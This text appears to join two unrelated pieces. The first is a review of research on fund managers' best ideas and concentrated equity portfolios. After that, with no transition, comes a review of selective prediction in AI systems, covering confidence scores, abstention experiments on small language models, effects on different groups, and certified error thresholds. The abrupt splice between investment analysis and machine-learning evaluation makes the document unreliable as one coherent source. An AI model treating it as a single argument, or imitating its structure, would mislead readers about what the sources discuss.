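Alexey Panchekha's *The Active Manager Paradox* (2019), an article on the CFA Institute's blog, reports success rates for baskets of stocks, not individual stocks. Panchekha split the holdings of 114 US equity funds into large overweights, large underweights and roughly neutral positions. The basket of large overweights beat the fund's benchmark in 84% of one-year periods before fees, and in 74% after an assumed fee of 0.85% a year. The other two groups beat it about half the time before fees.

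These rates are less impressive than they look. The analysis covers more than 400,000 one-year periods, but each fund's periods start a day apart, so neighbouring ones share nearly all their returns. The data begin in 2014 or 2016 and end in July 2019, so each fund has at most five separate years, all during a long rise in US share prices. The results also exclude trading costs, although the baskets changed every 14 days. The holdings themselves are estimates from a machine-learning system.

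The choice of funds is also a problem. Panchekha's firm, Turing Technology Associates, licenses technology for building portfolios of 10 to 15 active funds, and its clients and prospective clients had selected the 114 funds for such portfolios. If they preferred funds that had recently done well, the success rates were likely to be high from the start. The firm also has a commercial interest in showing that active managers' strongest picks are valuable. The article found an effect in the same direction as Antón and colleagues did, but it adds little independent evidence about the effect's size. The large overweights also made up 55% of the average portfolio, so the test was much less selective than one limited to each manager's single best idea.

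### Funds that hold few stocks

Antón and colleagues conclude that investors would benefit if managers held more concentrated portfolios. Owen Lamont, an economist and portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, disputes that this follows from their results. In *Concentrated portfolio managers*, he calls the results solid and mentions that he trained one of the researchers. But the study ranked stocks inside diversified portfolios. Lamont calls it "only a conjecture" that, if a manager's best idea beats the other 99 stocks in the fund, investors would do better to hire a manager who holds only that stock.

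The closest test of the conjecture is the record of funds that already hold few stocks. Acadian's *Concentrated Equity* (2024) examines 2,839 US stock strategies between 2013 and 2023, including ones that closed during the period, and ranks them by number of holdings. A typical strategy held 25 stocks in the narrowest tenth and 300 in the broadest. Managers in the narrowest tenth were clearly marketing their conviction, since 43% of the strategies had names with words such as "Focus", "Select" or "Best".

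These concentrated strategies did relatively poorly against their chosen benchmarks, even before fees. They did better than the others only from the late 2010s to mid-2021, when expensive growth stocks were rising sharply, and fell behind when those stocks slumped in 2022. Adjusting for the market, size, value and momentum improved their relative performance somewhat but revealed no superior stock picking.

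The returns also varied much more. The most concentrated tenth of strategies supplied 17% of the top tenth of performers and 20% of the bottom tenth, compared with about 10% of each if concentration made no difference. Anyone who looks only at the winners will therefore see many concentrated funds and may conclude that concentration works. Lamont mentions a five-stock hedge fund that was the best performer of 2024, gaining 122%, but had lost 77% in 2022. Leaving aside 2023, those two years would have turned a dollar into 51 cents.

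Lamont's article and the study both come from Acadian, which has a commercial interest in the answer. It runs systematic strategies, which use algorithms to choose among large numbers of stocks, and it competes with managers who offer portfolios of a few favourite stocks. Acadian left its own strategies out of the sample and tried several alternative tests, which gave similar results.

*Bold Portfolios* (Caquineau, Gorbatikov and Paganelli, 2026), a study for the fund research company Morningstar, reaches a similar conclusion. It covers more than 5,800 Europe-based funds over the ten years to September 2025. Its concentration score combines six measures: the number of holdings, the weight of the top ten, how unevenly the fund spreads its money across stocks, industries and sectors, and how much the stocks' movements offset one another. The study sorts funds by this score at the start of three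 separate three-year periods and compares what they earned afterwards.

The least concentrated third of funds earned 1.0 percentage point a year more than the most concentrated third. Concentrated funds also had a wider spread of returns, and their worst fall from a peak was about 2 points deeper on average. Caquineau and colleagues say the relationship between concentration and returns is weak overall and differs between markets. They also warn that index funds, which tend to be diversified, beat active funds during this period. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing index funds with active ones.

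The score is also only loosely related to conviction. One European fund with 200 stocks counts as more concentrated than average because it invests so heavily in financial companies. Another, with fewer than 30 stocks and about half its money in ten of them, scores only slightly above average because those stocks are spread across sectors. The second fund seems more like the work of a manager backing a few favourites. Acadian's count of holdings is a cruder measure, but it is closer to the policy of keeping only the best ideas.

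Academic studies are more divided. Sapp and Yan's *Security Concentration and Active Fund Management* (2008) found no evidence that US funds with few holdings did better before expenses. After expenses, they did significantly worse. When Sapp and Yan controlled for other fund characteristics, funds with more stocks performed better both before and after expenses. Concentrated funds were also more likely to close, so a sample of only surviving funds would overstate their performance.

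By contrast, Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2006), in *Industry Concentration and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that US funds concentrated in a few industries did better between 1984 and 2003, after adjusting for risk and style. A fund can specialize in an industry and still own dozens of its companies, so this is better evidence for the value of expertise than for holding only a few stocks. Brands, Brown and Gallagher, in *Portfolio Concentration and Investment Manager Performance*, also report a positive relationship between concentration and returns. *The effect of management design on the portfolio concentration and performance* (*Financial Analysts Journal*, 2016) finds that funds do better when they concentrate on the top one or two stocks within each sector. This is closer to the best-ideas result, since such a fund can hold its favourite stocks and still be diversified across sectors.

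*Challenging the Conventional Wisdom on Active Management* (Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley, 2019) reviews two decades of research on active funds. Lamont acknowledges that the review includes evidence more favourable to concentration but says there is still no consensus that concentrated funds do better. A later study by Chris Tidmore may explain the lack of consensus. According to Alpha Architect's *Does investing in a more concentrated fund result in better performance*, it found that concentration raises the returns of the most successful funds and lowers those of the least successful by about as much. If so, average returns would differ little between concentrated and diversified funds, and studies could disagree depending on which managers and years they cover.

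### Why managers hold more than their best ideas

Antón and colleagues argue that managers have good reasons of their own to diversify more than their clients need. This could explain why managers keep so many holdings even if most add nothing to returns.

One reason managers hold more than their best ideas is the size of the fund. Managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, and a fund can invest only so much in a single good idea before its own purchases push up the price. A manager who runs out of good ideas can still collect fees on extra money by putting it into ordinary stocks. Another reason is that managers bear risks their clients can spread. A client may have 2% of their savings in the fund, while the manager may have a career and much of their personal wealth tied to it. One disastrous position could end the business even if it was a reasonable bet.

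Regulations limit how concentrated many funds can be, and a narrow fund that does badly may attract lawsuits. Investors also encourage managers to diversify by judging each fund on its own. Antón and colleagues single out Morningstar's star ratings, which penalize volatility and strongly influence where investors put their money.

They use a simple model to show what this could cost clients. Each manager has one good idea with an expected alpha of 4% a year and otherwise holds the market. If a client has only one manager, that manager gets the best balance of return and risk by putting 11% of the fund into the idea. If the client spreads money across five equally skilled managers, each should put in about half, because the risks of the five separate ideas partly cancel out. With 50 managers, the client's return per unit of risk is 0.4 if each manager balances return and risk for their own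 fund alone, and 0.6 if the managers do what is best for the client without betting against the market.

This is a reasonable explanation of why managers hold so many stocks. It also suggests giving less weight to deep losses in a single concentrated fund, since they matter less to a client who holds many such funds. But the model assumes that the 4% alpha survives when managers put far more money into their ideas, which is the point in dispute. Managers would have these incentives to diversify whether or not their best ideas were any good, so the incentives are not evidence that concentrated funds would earn more.

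Diversifying across concentrated managers may also be harder than the model implies, because the model assumes that the managers' ideas are unrelated. Lamont points out that two well-known focused funds of the early 2000s both held Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Acadian found that concentrated strategies often had unintended exposures to particular kinds of stock.

### Explaining the discrepancy

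Higher fees explain part of what investors in concentrated funds lost. Caquineau and colleagues found that the most concentrated third of active funds charged 0.31 percentage points a year more than the least concentrated third. But fees can't explain the results of Acadian or Sapp and Yan, who found no advantage to concentration even before fees.

Style bets probably explain more. Acadian's concentrated strategies did well during a boom in growth stocks and badly when it ended, which looks more like a shared bet than stock-picking skill. Acadian also cites a 2012 study in which hypothetical portfolios of funds' largest active positions outperformed mainly when the market was doing well. Managers' best ideas also leaned towards growth and momentum stocks, but some advantage remained after Antón and colleagues adjusted for both.

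Another possibility is that concentrated funds attract different managers. Acadian found that concentrated funds tend to be newer and smaller, and some may exist because concentration was fashionable. The best way to test this is to follow the same fund before and after it concentrates. Fulkerson and Riley (2019), in *Portfolio concentration and mutual fund performance*, did this and found that performance improved after funds concentrated. This is the strongest evidence for concentration among actual funds, but the managers chose when to concentrate. Fulkerson and Riley argue that managers should do so when they have especially valuable information, so the improvement may not extend to managers whose clients tell them to own fewer stocks.

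*Active Share and Portfolio Concentration* (Ervolini and Gadsden, 2021) describes how concentrating a portfolio can go wrong. A manager who buys 30 stocks a year may need only half of them to do well. If the same manager has to choose 8 to 12, the share of winners may drop to a third, because they don't know which part of their old process produced the winners or they become anxious about each choice. Other managers build up their larger positions too slowly, use the time they have gained to trade too much, or grow attached to what they own. In an interview with Institutional Investor, Ervolini compared the change to altering a golf swing.

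The case studies cover five funds, one of which had always been concentrated. The other four cut their holdings, and three of them then did worse. One of those three went from 45 stocks to 38, trailed the market for three years, and recovered after returning to its old approach. The fourth concentrated slowly over many years and kept doing well. Five case studies can show that managers' conviction may change when they have to fill a portfolio with their highest-conviction picks, but not how often this happens. Ervolini also ran a firm that analyses managers' skill, and the paper recommends that kind of analysis.

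A simpler explanation is that a fund with 25 stocks isn't very selective by the standard of the best-ideas study, where the alpha was 37 basis points a month for the top idea, 22 for the top five, and lower still from the sixth onwards. Suppose a manager puts equal amounts into 25 stocks, of which the top five earn an alpha of 22 basis points a month and the rest earn none. The portfolio then earns an alpha of 4.4 basis points a month, or about half a percentage point a year. That is no better than the 6 basis points a month that Antón and colleagues measured for all holdings in ordinary funds, where the largest positions already carry more weight.

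If the manager puts half the money into the top five instead, the alpha rises to 11 basis points a month, or 1.3% a year. Higher trading costs and a few poor choices could erase much of that. So concentrated funds could fail to outperform noticeably even if managers can identify their best ideas and remain just as good at it after concentrating.

An advantage this small would also be very hard to detect in one fund's record. If each of the 25 stocks has a stock-specific volatility of 37% a year, and these stock-specific movements are unrelated, the equal-weighted portfolio's return will typically differ from the market's by about 7.4 percentage points a year. It would take about 800 years of returns to distinguish an alpha of half a percentage point from luck at the usual standard of two standard errors. Edwards and Lazzara (2019) also argue in *Fooled by Conviction* that high-conviction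 investing makes skill harder to detect, although their employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, sells indexes that compete with active managers.

Concentration also makes any confident error more costly. Lamont describes a manager who had 17% of a fund in Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2019 and said in 2020 that he was "extremely comfortable" with the investment. Wirecard's shares later fell by about 98%. A position of that size would have cost the fund almost 17% of its value, whereas an equally weighted position in a 160-stock portfolio would have cost it 0.6%. Lamont chose the example because it was a disaster, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are. But Antón and colleagues themselves think managers are probably too optimistic about their best ideas, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

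The best-ideas result therefore supports pooling many managers' top picks, rather than telling each manager to own fewer stocks. The portfolio that earned 37 basis points a month took one stock from each of many managers, who kept running diversified funds and had no reason to choose differently. The closest real equivalent is a firm that pools picks in this way. Antón and colleagues mention Tiger Management, a hedge fund firm where analysts reportedly passed their best ideas to the founder, Julian Robertson, who chose among them. Lamont likewise suspects that managers with a handful of good ideas are more likely to work in hedge funds that combine many teams than in concentrated funds of their own. Even in such firms, managers might choose differently once they knew that only their top pick would count.

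## Experiments on data like the training data

Researchers can test an AI system's confidence by running the system on cases with known answers. The simplest experiments take these test cases from the same source as the training data. Withholding less confident answers is most likely to work under these conditions. In such experiments, image classifiers have reached low error rates while still answering most cases. Small language models also tend to make fewer errors on their most confident answers, but often still too many to meet a strict error target.

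### Image classifiers

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured confidence by the probability a network assigns to its top answer. Their network correctly classified about 93.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Aiming for a 1% error rate, they used about 5,000 images to choose a confidence threshold below which the network would not answer, then tested it on another 5,000. The network classified 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

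To get there, it withheld its answers on about 1,070 images. It would have got roughly 290 of them wrong and 780 right, so it withheld nearly three correct answers for every wrong one.

ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, is harder. At 60% coverage, the network's top answer was wrong 10% of the time. With a more elaborate score, computed by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its output varies, the top answer was wrong more than 20% of the time at the same coverage. The two scores had performed almost identically on CIFAR-10, so a score's success on one dataset is a weak guide to its performance on another.

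Rabanser and Papernot compared the top-answer probability with three alternatives on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, using three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the E-AURC, the average gap between a real ranking and a perfect one. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful images while the network is learning, narrowed the gap slightly, and ensembles of five separately trained networks narrowed it most. This fits the theory that a better ranking needs new information about individual cases, though Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that earlier studies found small gains from temperature scaling.

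A second network was also trained to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, this network gained almost no advantage over the classifier's plain confidence score as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over both the plain and the temperature-scaled scores. On a dataset of 196 types of car, it improved even on self-adaptive training, and its advantage was consistently small only over the ensemble. So the plain score seems close to the best available on an easy task, but it misses usable information when there are many similar categories.

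The choice of metric can also determine which confidence score looks best. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets and proposed a metric that measures the average risk of an undetected error. Using this metric substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the six datasets.

### Fewer mistakes or a better ranking?

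Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller set of experiments on language models. They gave multiple-choice questions from two tests to the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, and used the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The larger model had a lower E-AURC on both tests, which they take as evidence that a more capable model narrows the gap.

But E-AURC also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, even if it ranks them no better. For a model with accuracy a, a random ranking has an expected E-AURC of −a × ln(a), which is 0.308 at 59.6% accuracy and 0.219 at 74.5%. Dividing each model's E-AURC by the figure for a random ranking, then subtracting the result from 1, puts its scores on a scale where 0% is random and 100% is perfect.

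| Test | Model size | Accuracy | E-AURC | Distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 65% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 65% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 65% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 63% |

By this measure, tripling the model's size did not improve the ranking. The larger model is still more useful because it makes fewer errors at any given coverage, but this advantage seems to come from knowing more answers rather than from being better at spotting its own mistakes.

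The ranking was also much better on easy questions than on difficult ones. For the smaller model, the E-AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. A random ranking has an expected E-AURC of at most 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy, so the ranking on the difficult quarter was at most 14% of the way from random to perfect. A person who used this model mainly for difficult questions would benefit much less from abstention than the average over the whole test suggests.

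### Comparing confidence scores on the same questions

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons for language models that write their own answers, in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, covering general trivia, biomedical research and medical exams. Each model answered every question once, and another language model judged whether the answer was correct. They used 700 questions from each collection for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

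They compared four scores. Average token probability needs only the original answer, while semantic entropy needs ten more answers. The other two are probes that run just before the model starts to write, one trained to predict whether semantic entropy will be high and the other whether the answer will be right. The last row of the table combines the correctness probe with semantic entropy. All figures are AUROCs averaged over the four models.

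| Confidence score | Trivia | Biomedical research | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Probe for correctness | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Correctness probe and semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy was the best single score on all three collections, but it takes much more computation because the model has to generate extra answers. The correctness probe came fairly close on trivia and adds almost no computation once trained, though training it requires several hundred questions with known answers. Token probability did worst on trivia and biomedical research. Its AUROC for Gemma on trivia was 0.504, no better than guessing.

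The results behind these averages differed between models. On trivia, semantic entropy did better than the correctness probe for Llama (0.884 to 0.813) but worse for Qwen (0.844 to 0.888). With only 150 test questions, each figure could easily be off by several hundredths. Still, an engineer probably can't assume that the score with the best published average will be the best one for a different model.

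Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the correctness probe generally improves on entropy scores alone. Their detailed results support this more strongly for the scores that take little compute than for semantic entropy. Adding the probe to token probability raises the average AUROC on trivia from 0.65 to 0.81, although the probe alone achieves 0.80. Adding it to semantic entropy raises the AUROC slightly on trivia but lowers it slightly on the other two collections.

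With every score, abstention was least effective on the medical exam questions, which were also the hardest. The models answered about 21% of them correctly, compared with 44% of the biomedical questions and 61% of the trivia questions.

### Confident errors at strict targets

Semantic entropy is zero when all ten extra answers mean the same thing, whether or not they are right. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen had zero entropy on many trivia questions, including some that it got wrong. These errors tie with correct answers for the highest confidence, so no entropy threshold can separate them. The correctness probe gave the tied answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

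The effect on a strict target was clearest on the biomedical questions for Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model that got about half of them right. When Phillips and colleagues ranked its answers by the entropy-based scores alone, they couldn't get the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly all of them. They also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the error rate on new questions was from each target. Adding the probe reduced the average gap from 18.7 percentage points to 7.0 with token probability, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 with semantic entropy.

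The probe helped, but a miss of six points is serious when the target is 5%, so the system still wasn't dependable. Adding the probe to semantic entropy worsened Ministral's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved its E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114, because the probe moved some errors away from the top of the ranking.

Confident errors may not be the only reason for the missed targets. Phillips and colleagues chose each threshold on 150 questions, taking the one with the highest coverage that met the target. At 20% coverage, that leaves 30 answers, so a 5% target allows only one error. A threshold selected this way on so few answers will tend to have a higher error rate on new questions, even if the confidence score is good, because of the optimizer's curse. Methods that certify an error rate add a safety margin to allow for this.

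Gemma got only 17% of the medical exam questions right, so even a perfect ranking would have let it answer only that share without an error. Six of the seven scores and combinations gave identical results for Gemma, apparently because the thresholds kept it from answering any questions at targets up to 30%.

### One hundred maths problems

In a much smaller experiment, Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, gave 100 grade-school maths problems to a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The model attempted each problem four times, and its most common answer was right on 62 of the 100.

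Kaliaperumal then built a confidence score from seven simple signals, including the share of the four solutions that agreed, the number of different answers, whether the winning answer matched the model's single best attempt, and how long the solutions were. A small statistical model combined the signals, scoring each problem with weights learned only from other problems. The score's AUROC was 0.833.

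The paper gives the number of correct answers in the top 50, the top 75 and all 100. Subtracting each total from the next gives the number of correct answers in ranks 51 to 75 and 76 to 100.

| Confidence rank | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 47 | 3 | 94% |
| 51 to 75 | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| 76 to 100 | 9 | 16 | 36% |

The model got 47 problems right in the top half and 15 in the bottom half. That difference is far too large to be luck, so the score did identify a group of problems that the model could solve. The top 50 contained three errors, fewer than the roughly seven that an AUROC of 0.833 would imply if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves with the same spread.

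In the bottom half, the model got 9 of 25 problems right in the least confident quarter and 6 of 25 in the quarter above it. This difference could easily be chance, because randomly dividing the 15 correct answers between the two groups would produce a split at least this uneven 54% of the time. We can't tell from these data whether the score ranks the bottom half badly or not at all. This may not matter much in practice, since the model was wrong on 70% of those problems and a careful user would withhold all its answers to them.

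The uncertainty in the 94% matters more. With 47 right out of 50, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. To be 95% sure that the error rate was below 5%, someone would need 153 answers with no more than three errors, which means testing about 306 problems at 50% coverage.

The result may also somewhat overstate how well the confidence score works, because Kaliaperumal designed the score after seeing which of the 100 answers were right. He did fix the signals and the coverage levels before calculating the results. He calls the analysis exploratory and says it needs confirmation on new data. It covers only one small model, one kind of problem and one set of random samples.

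### Did the model know the answer?

Some confident errors might be recoverable, because a model can get a question wrong even when it is able to produce the right answer. In the maths experiment, at least one of the four solutions was right on 79 problems, but the most common answer was right on only 62. So on 17 of the 38 problems where the most common answer was wrong, the model had produced the right answer at least once.

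Most of these errors are not confident, though. If one of the four solutions was right and the final answer was wrong, the solutions must have disagreed, which lowers the confidence score. Repeated sampling is therefore good at exposing errors on questions a model sometimes gets right, but not errors like Qwen's wrong trivia answers with zero entropy.

The correctness probe's success on those trivia answers doesn't show that Qwen knew the right answers. The probe uses the model's activations before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. It could do this by detecting that a topic is obscure, even if the activations contain no trace of the correct answer. To show that a model knew the right answer when it gave a wrong one, researchers would have to get the right answer out of the same model, for example by rewording the question, and show that it had been highly confident in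 the wrong one.

### Training a model to rank its answers

Most language models are trained to give good answers, and their confidence ranking is a by-product. Luo and colleagues instead rewarded models for stating more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. At each training step, they ranked a pool of 1,536 answers by stated confidence and penalized a wrong answer in first place about 11 times as heavily as one in the middle.

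They compared this with two other kinds of training. One, the standard method for improving reasoning in maths and code, rewards only correct answers. The other also rewards calibration. The table shows their results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions similar to its training data.

| Training reward | Factual questions: AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 10% coverage | Maths: AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 10% coverage |
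|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 62.2% | 54.0% | 0.41 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| Correct answers | 0.56 | 58.2% | 54.5% | 0.28 | 28.5% | 27.8% |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.51 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 0.26 | 26.4% | 23.3% |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 42.8% | 34.0% | 0.24 | 23.6% | 21.2% |

Training for ranking gave the best results in every column. On the factual questions, which require combining several pieces of information, it cut the error rate at 10% coverage from 54% to 34%. This improvement came mainly from better ranking, since overall accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of training. In maths, most of the improvement came from learning to give correct answers, and training for ranking added only a little.

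Luo and colleagues compared the stated confidence of the three trained models on factual questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, so that differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison. The model trained only on correct answers stated an average confidence of 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong. With the calibration reward, the averages were 45% and 39%. With the ranking reward, they were 89% and 52%, a much more useful difference for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model with the calibration reward was still better calibrated than the one with the ranking reward, even though its ranking was worse.

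However, all of the models still made many errors among their most confident answers. In maths, the best model was wrong on 23.6% of its most confident half and 21.2% of its most confident tenth. Withholding four-fifths of the answers in that half reduced the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points, leaving it far above a target such as 5%.

Luo and colleagues also tested the model on medical exam questions, which were not part of its training. It was right on a little under 60% of them overall, and they chose a threshold to raise this to 75%. The model met the target by answering only 3% of the test questions. Of these roughly 38 answers, 30 were right, so its true accuracy at that threshold could be from about 64% to 89%.

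In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) also build selective prediction into a model's training. They report that on trivia, common-sense and medical questions, their method abstains better than standard methods while keeping accuracy high. Two groups have now found gains from this kind of training, but neither tested it on long answers, which may contain both correct and incorrect claims.

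### Larger models

Nearly all of these language models have between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Phillips and colleagues warn that frontier models may fail in different ways. The Gemma results suggest that rankings don't automatically improve with size, but they come from only two small models, and much larger models may behave differently.

*Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) tested a chain of language models that could abstain. When the chain abstained on 20% of MMLU questions, its error rate was 30% lower than that of Llama 3 405B, one of the largest open models at the time. If the chain was as accurate overall as the large model, the withheld fifth contained 44% of the errors, so abstention removed errors at a little over twice the rate of random choice. That is a useful reduction, but the ranking was far from perfect.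 The paper also found that step-by-step reasoning did not help with selective prediction when models wrote free-form answers. Asking the question without such reasoning brought the error rate down to zero on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only at high rates of abstention.

Frontier models' confidence is also harder to test because they make so few mistakes. Kaliaperumal cites an independent evaluation in which Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. That leaves about 15 failures, too few to measure precisely how well the model's confidence ranks correct solutions above wrong ones. Researchers would need harder tests or many more tasks to measure this.

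### Differences between groups

Abstention can make a system more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues that found selective classification can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

An example with two possible answers shows how this can happen. Each output has a score whose size is the system's confidence and whose sign is positive if the output is right and negative if it is wrong. The system can use only the size, so a threshold of 1 keeps every output that scores above 1 or below −1. Nine-tenths of cases come from group A and the rest from group B. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Group A's curve is centred at 1.28, so the system is right 90% of the time in that group. Group B's is centred at −0.25, so the system is right 40% of the time there.

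| | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 62% | 98% |
| Group B | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Everyone | 85% | 59% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, but accuracy in group B falls from 40% to 32%, so most of the high-confidence outputs for that group are wrong. A stricter threshold for group B would make this worse. The system needs a better predictor for that group, or a confidence score that is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

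A system can get most cases in a group wrong if it relies on a clue that is misleading for that group. For instance, a classifier that has learned to identify cows partly by the grass around them might confidently misidentify cows on a beach. If such cases are rare in the test data, they barely affect the overall error rate.

The gap can widen even if abstention improves accuracy for both groups. If the system were right 55% of the time in group B, the same threshold would raise that to about 60%. Group A's accuracy would rise from 90% to 98%, so the gap would grow from 35 to nearly 39 percentage points. The system would also withhold answers in a much larger share of group B's cases, so its members would face more delays or referrals.

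*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by controlling the error rate within groups as well as overall. That can protect a group from a high error rate, but if the system ranks the group's cases poorly, it may have to withhold most of them. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. They recommend publishing results separately for each group and documenting what happens to withheld cases.

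## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Because of the optimizer's curse, a threshold that keeps errors to 5% on past cases may let through more on new ones. To allow for this, an engineer can set aside some labelled cases, known as a calibration set, and use statistical methods to find a threshold that will keep the error rate on future cases below a target with, say, 95% confidence. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a poor one lowers coverage.

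### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labelled cases and wants at most 5% of the system's answers to be wrong. The system answers every case and gives each answer a confidence score. The engineer then counts the accepted answers, and the errors among them, at each of five thresholds fixed in advance.

The next step is to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). At 95% confidence, this bound is the highest true error rate that would have at least a 5% chance of producing no more errors than were observed.

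| Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 400 | 11 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 6.5% |

Going by the observed error rate, the engineer would accept 500 answers. With the 95% bound, the engineer would accept only 400, but that bound doesn't account for having tried five thresholds. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too loose, so the chance of at least one such mistake could be as high as 25%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the five tests, so each bound must hold with 99% confidence. The lowest threshold that passes accepts 300 answers, so coverage is 30%.

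*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. The engineer can then use the 95% bounds and accept 400 answers. This is valid because the engineer can accept a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and that single test has a 5% risk of error.

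The search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases. With a 5% target, a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 cases fails even if every answer is right, and the search ends there. *I-CALM* (2026) reduces this problem by running the search from several starting points.

### How many labelled cases this takes

Suppose the engineer fixes a single threshold in advance and wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on accepted cases is below 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n accepted cases would be 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The engineer therefore needs 299 accepted cases without a mistake, which takes about 1,500 labelled cases if the threshold accepts 20% of them.

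One mistake raises the requirement from 299 accepted cases to 473, and two raise it to 628. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the target, would get through 299 cases without a mistake only 22% of the time. The engineer therefore needs either a system with an error rate well below the target or a much larger calibration set.

The required number of accepted cases without a mistake also depends on the method. Correcting for 23 candidate thresholds raises it from 299 to 611. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that some of these methods use instead of Clopper–Pearson, requires almost 15,000 even for one threshold.

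Thresholds with very low coverage are hard to certify because only accepted answers count toward the estimated error rate. With 30 accepted answers, the formula in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) guarantees only that the observed error rate is within about 25 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, collected 2,326 answers from five language models to 500 competition maths problems. About 4.3% of the answers were wrong. The researchers fixed 23 rules for accepting an answer, based on checks such as solving the problem again and seeing whether the answers agreed. They then divided the data into calibration and test cases in 15 ways. With a strict target error rate of 1.5%, they found a rule that passed on all 15 splits. Coverage averaged 76.1%, and the error rate on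 the test cases was always below the target.

With a target of 0.5%, a rule passed on only five of the 15 splits, probably because there were too few cases. With 23 rules, certifying 0.5% requires 1,224 accepted answers with no mistakes. Ten of the splits used half of the problems for calibration, which provides only about 1,160 answers, so no rule could have passed on them even if every answer had been right. The models' own confidence scores did not pass at any target from 0.5% to 2%, although they ranked answers better than chance.

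### Guarantees on average and for one calibration set

The guarantees described so far hold with high probability. At least 95% of calibration sets will produce either a threshold that meets the target or no threshold at all. Some methods guarantee only that the error rate meets the target on average over calibration sets. Such a method could meet a 5% target even if half of all calibration sets led to an error rate of 2% and the other half to 8%. An engineer with one calibration set wouldn't know which error rate to expect.

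Lin and Dong (2026) compared several methods on conversational and medical questions in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They set a target error rate of 15% and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. The table averages their results over the models and datasets.

| How the threshold is chosen | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits with more than 15% errors |
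|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate, with no safety margin | 61% | 16.5% | 66% |
| Guarantee on average | 56% | 14.7% | 22% |
| High-probability guarantee, Clopper–Pearson | 45% | 12.1% | 2% |
| High-probability guarantee, Hoeffding | 39% | 10.6% | Under 1% |

Moving from the average guarantee to the Clopper–Pearson method reduced coverage by about 10 percentage points, but the target was missed much less often. Lin and Dong also propose their own method, but its published formula would reject every threshold at this target unless at least six cases tied for the highest confidence, so their results for it are hard to interpret.

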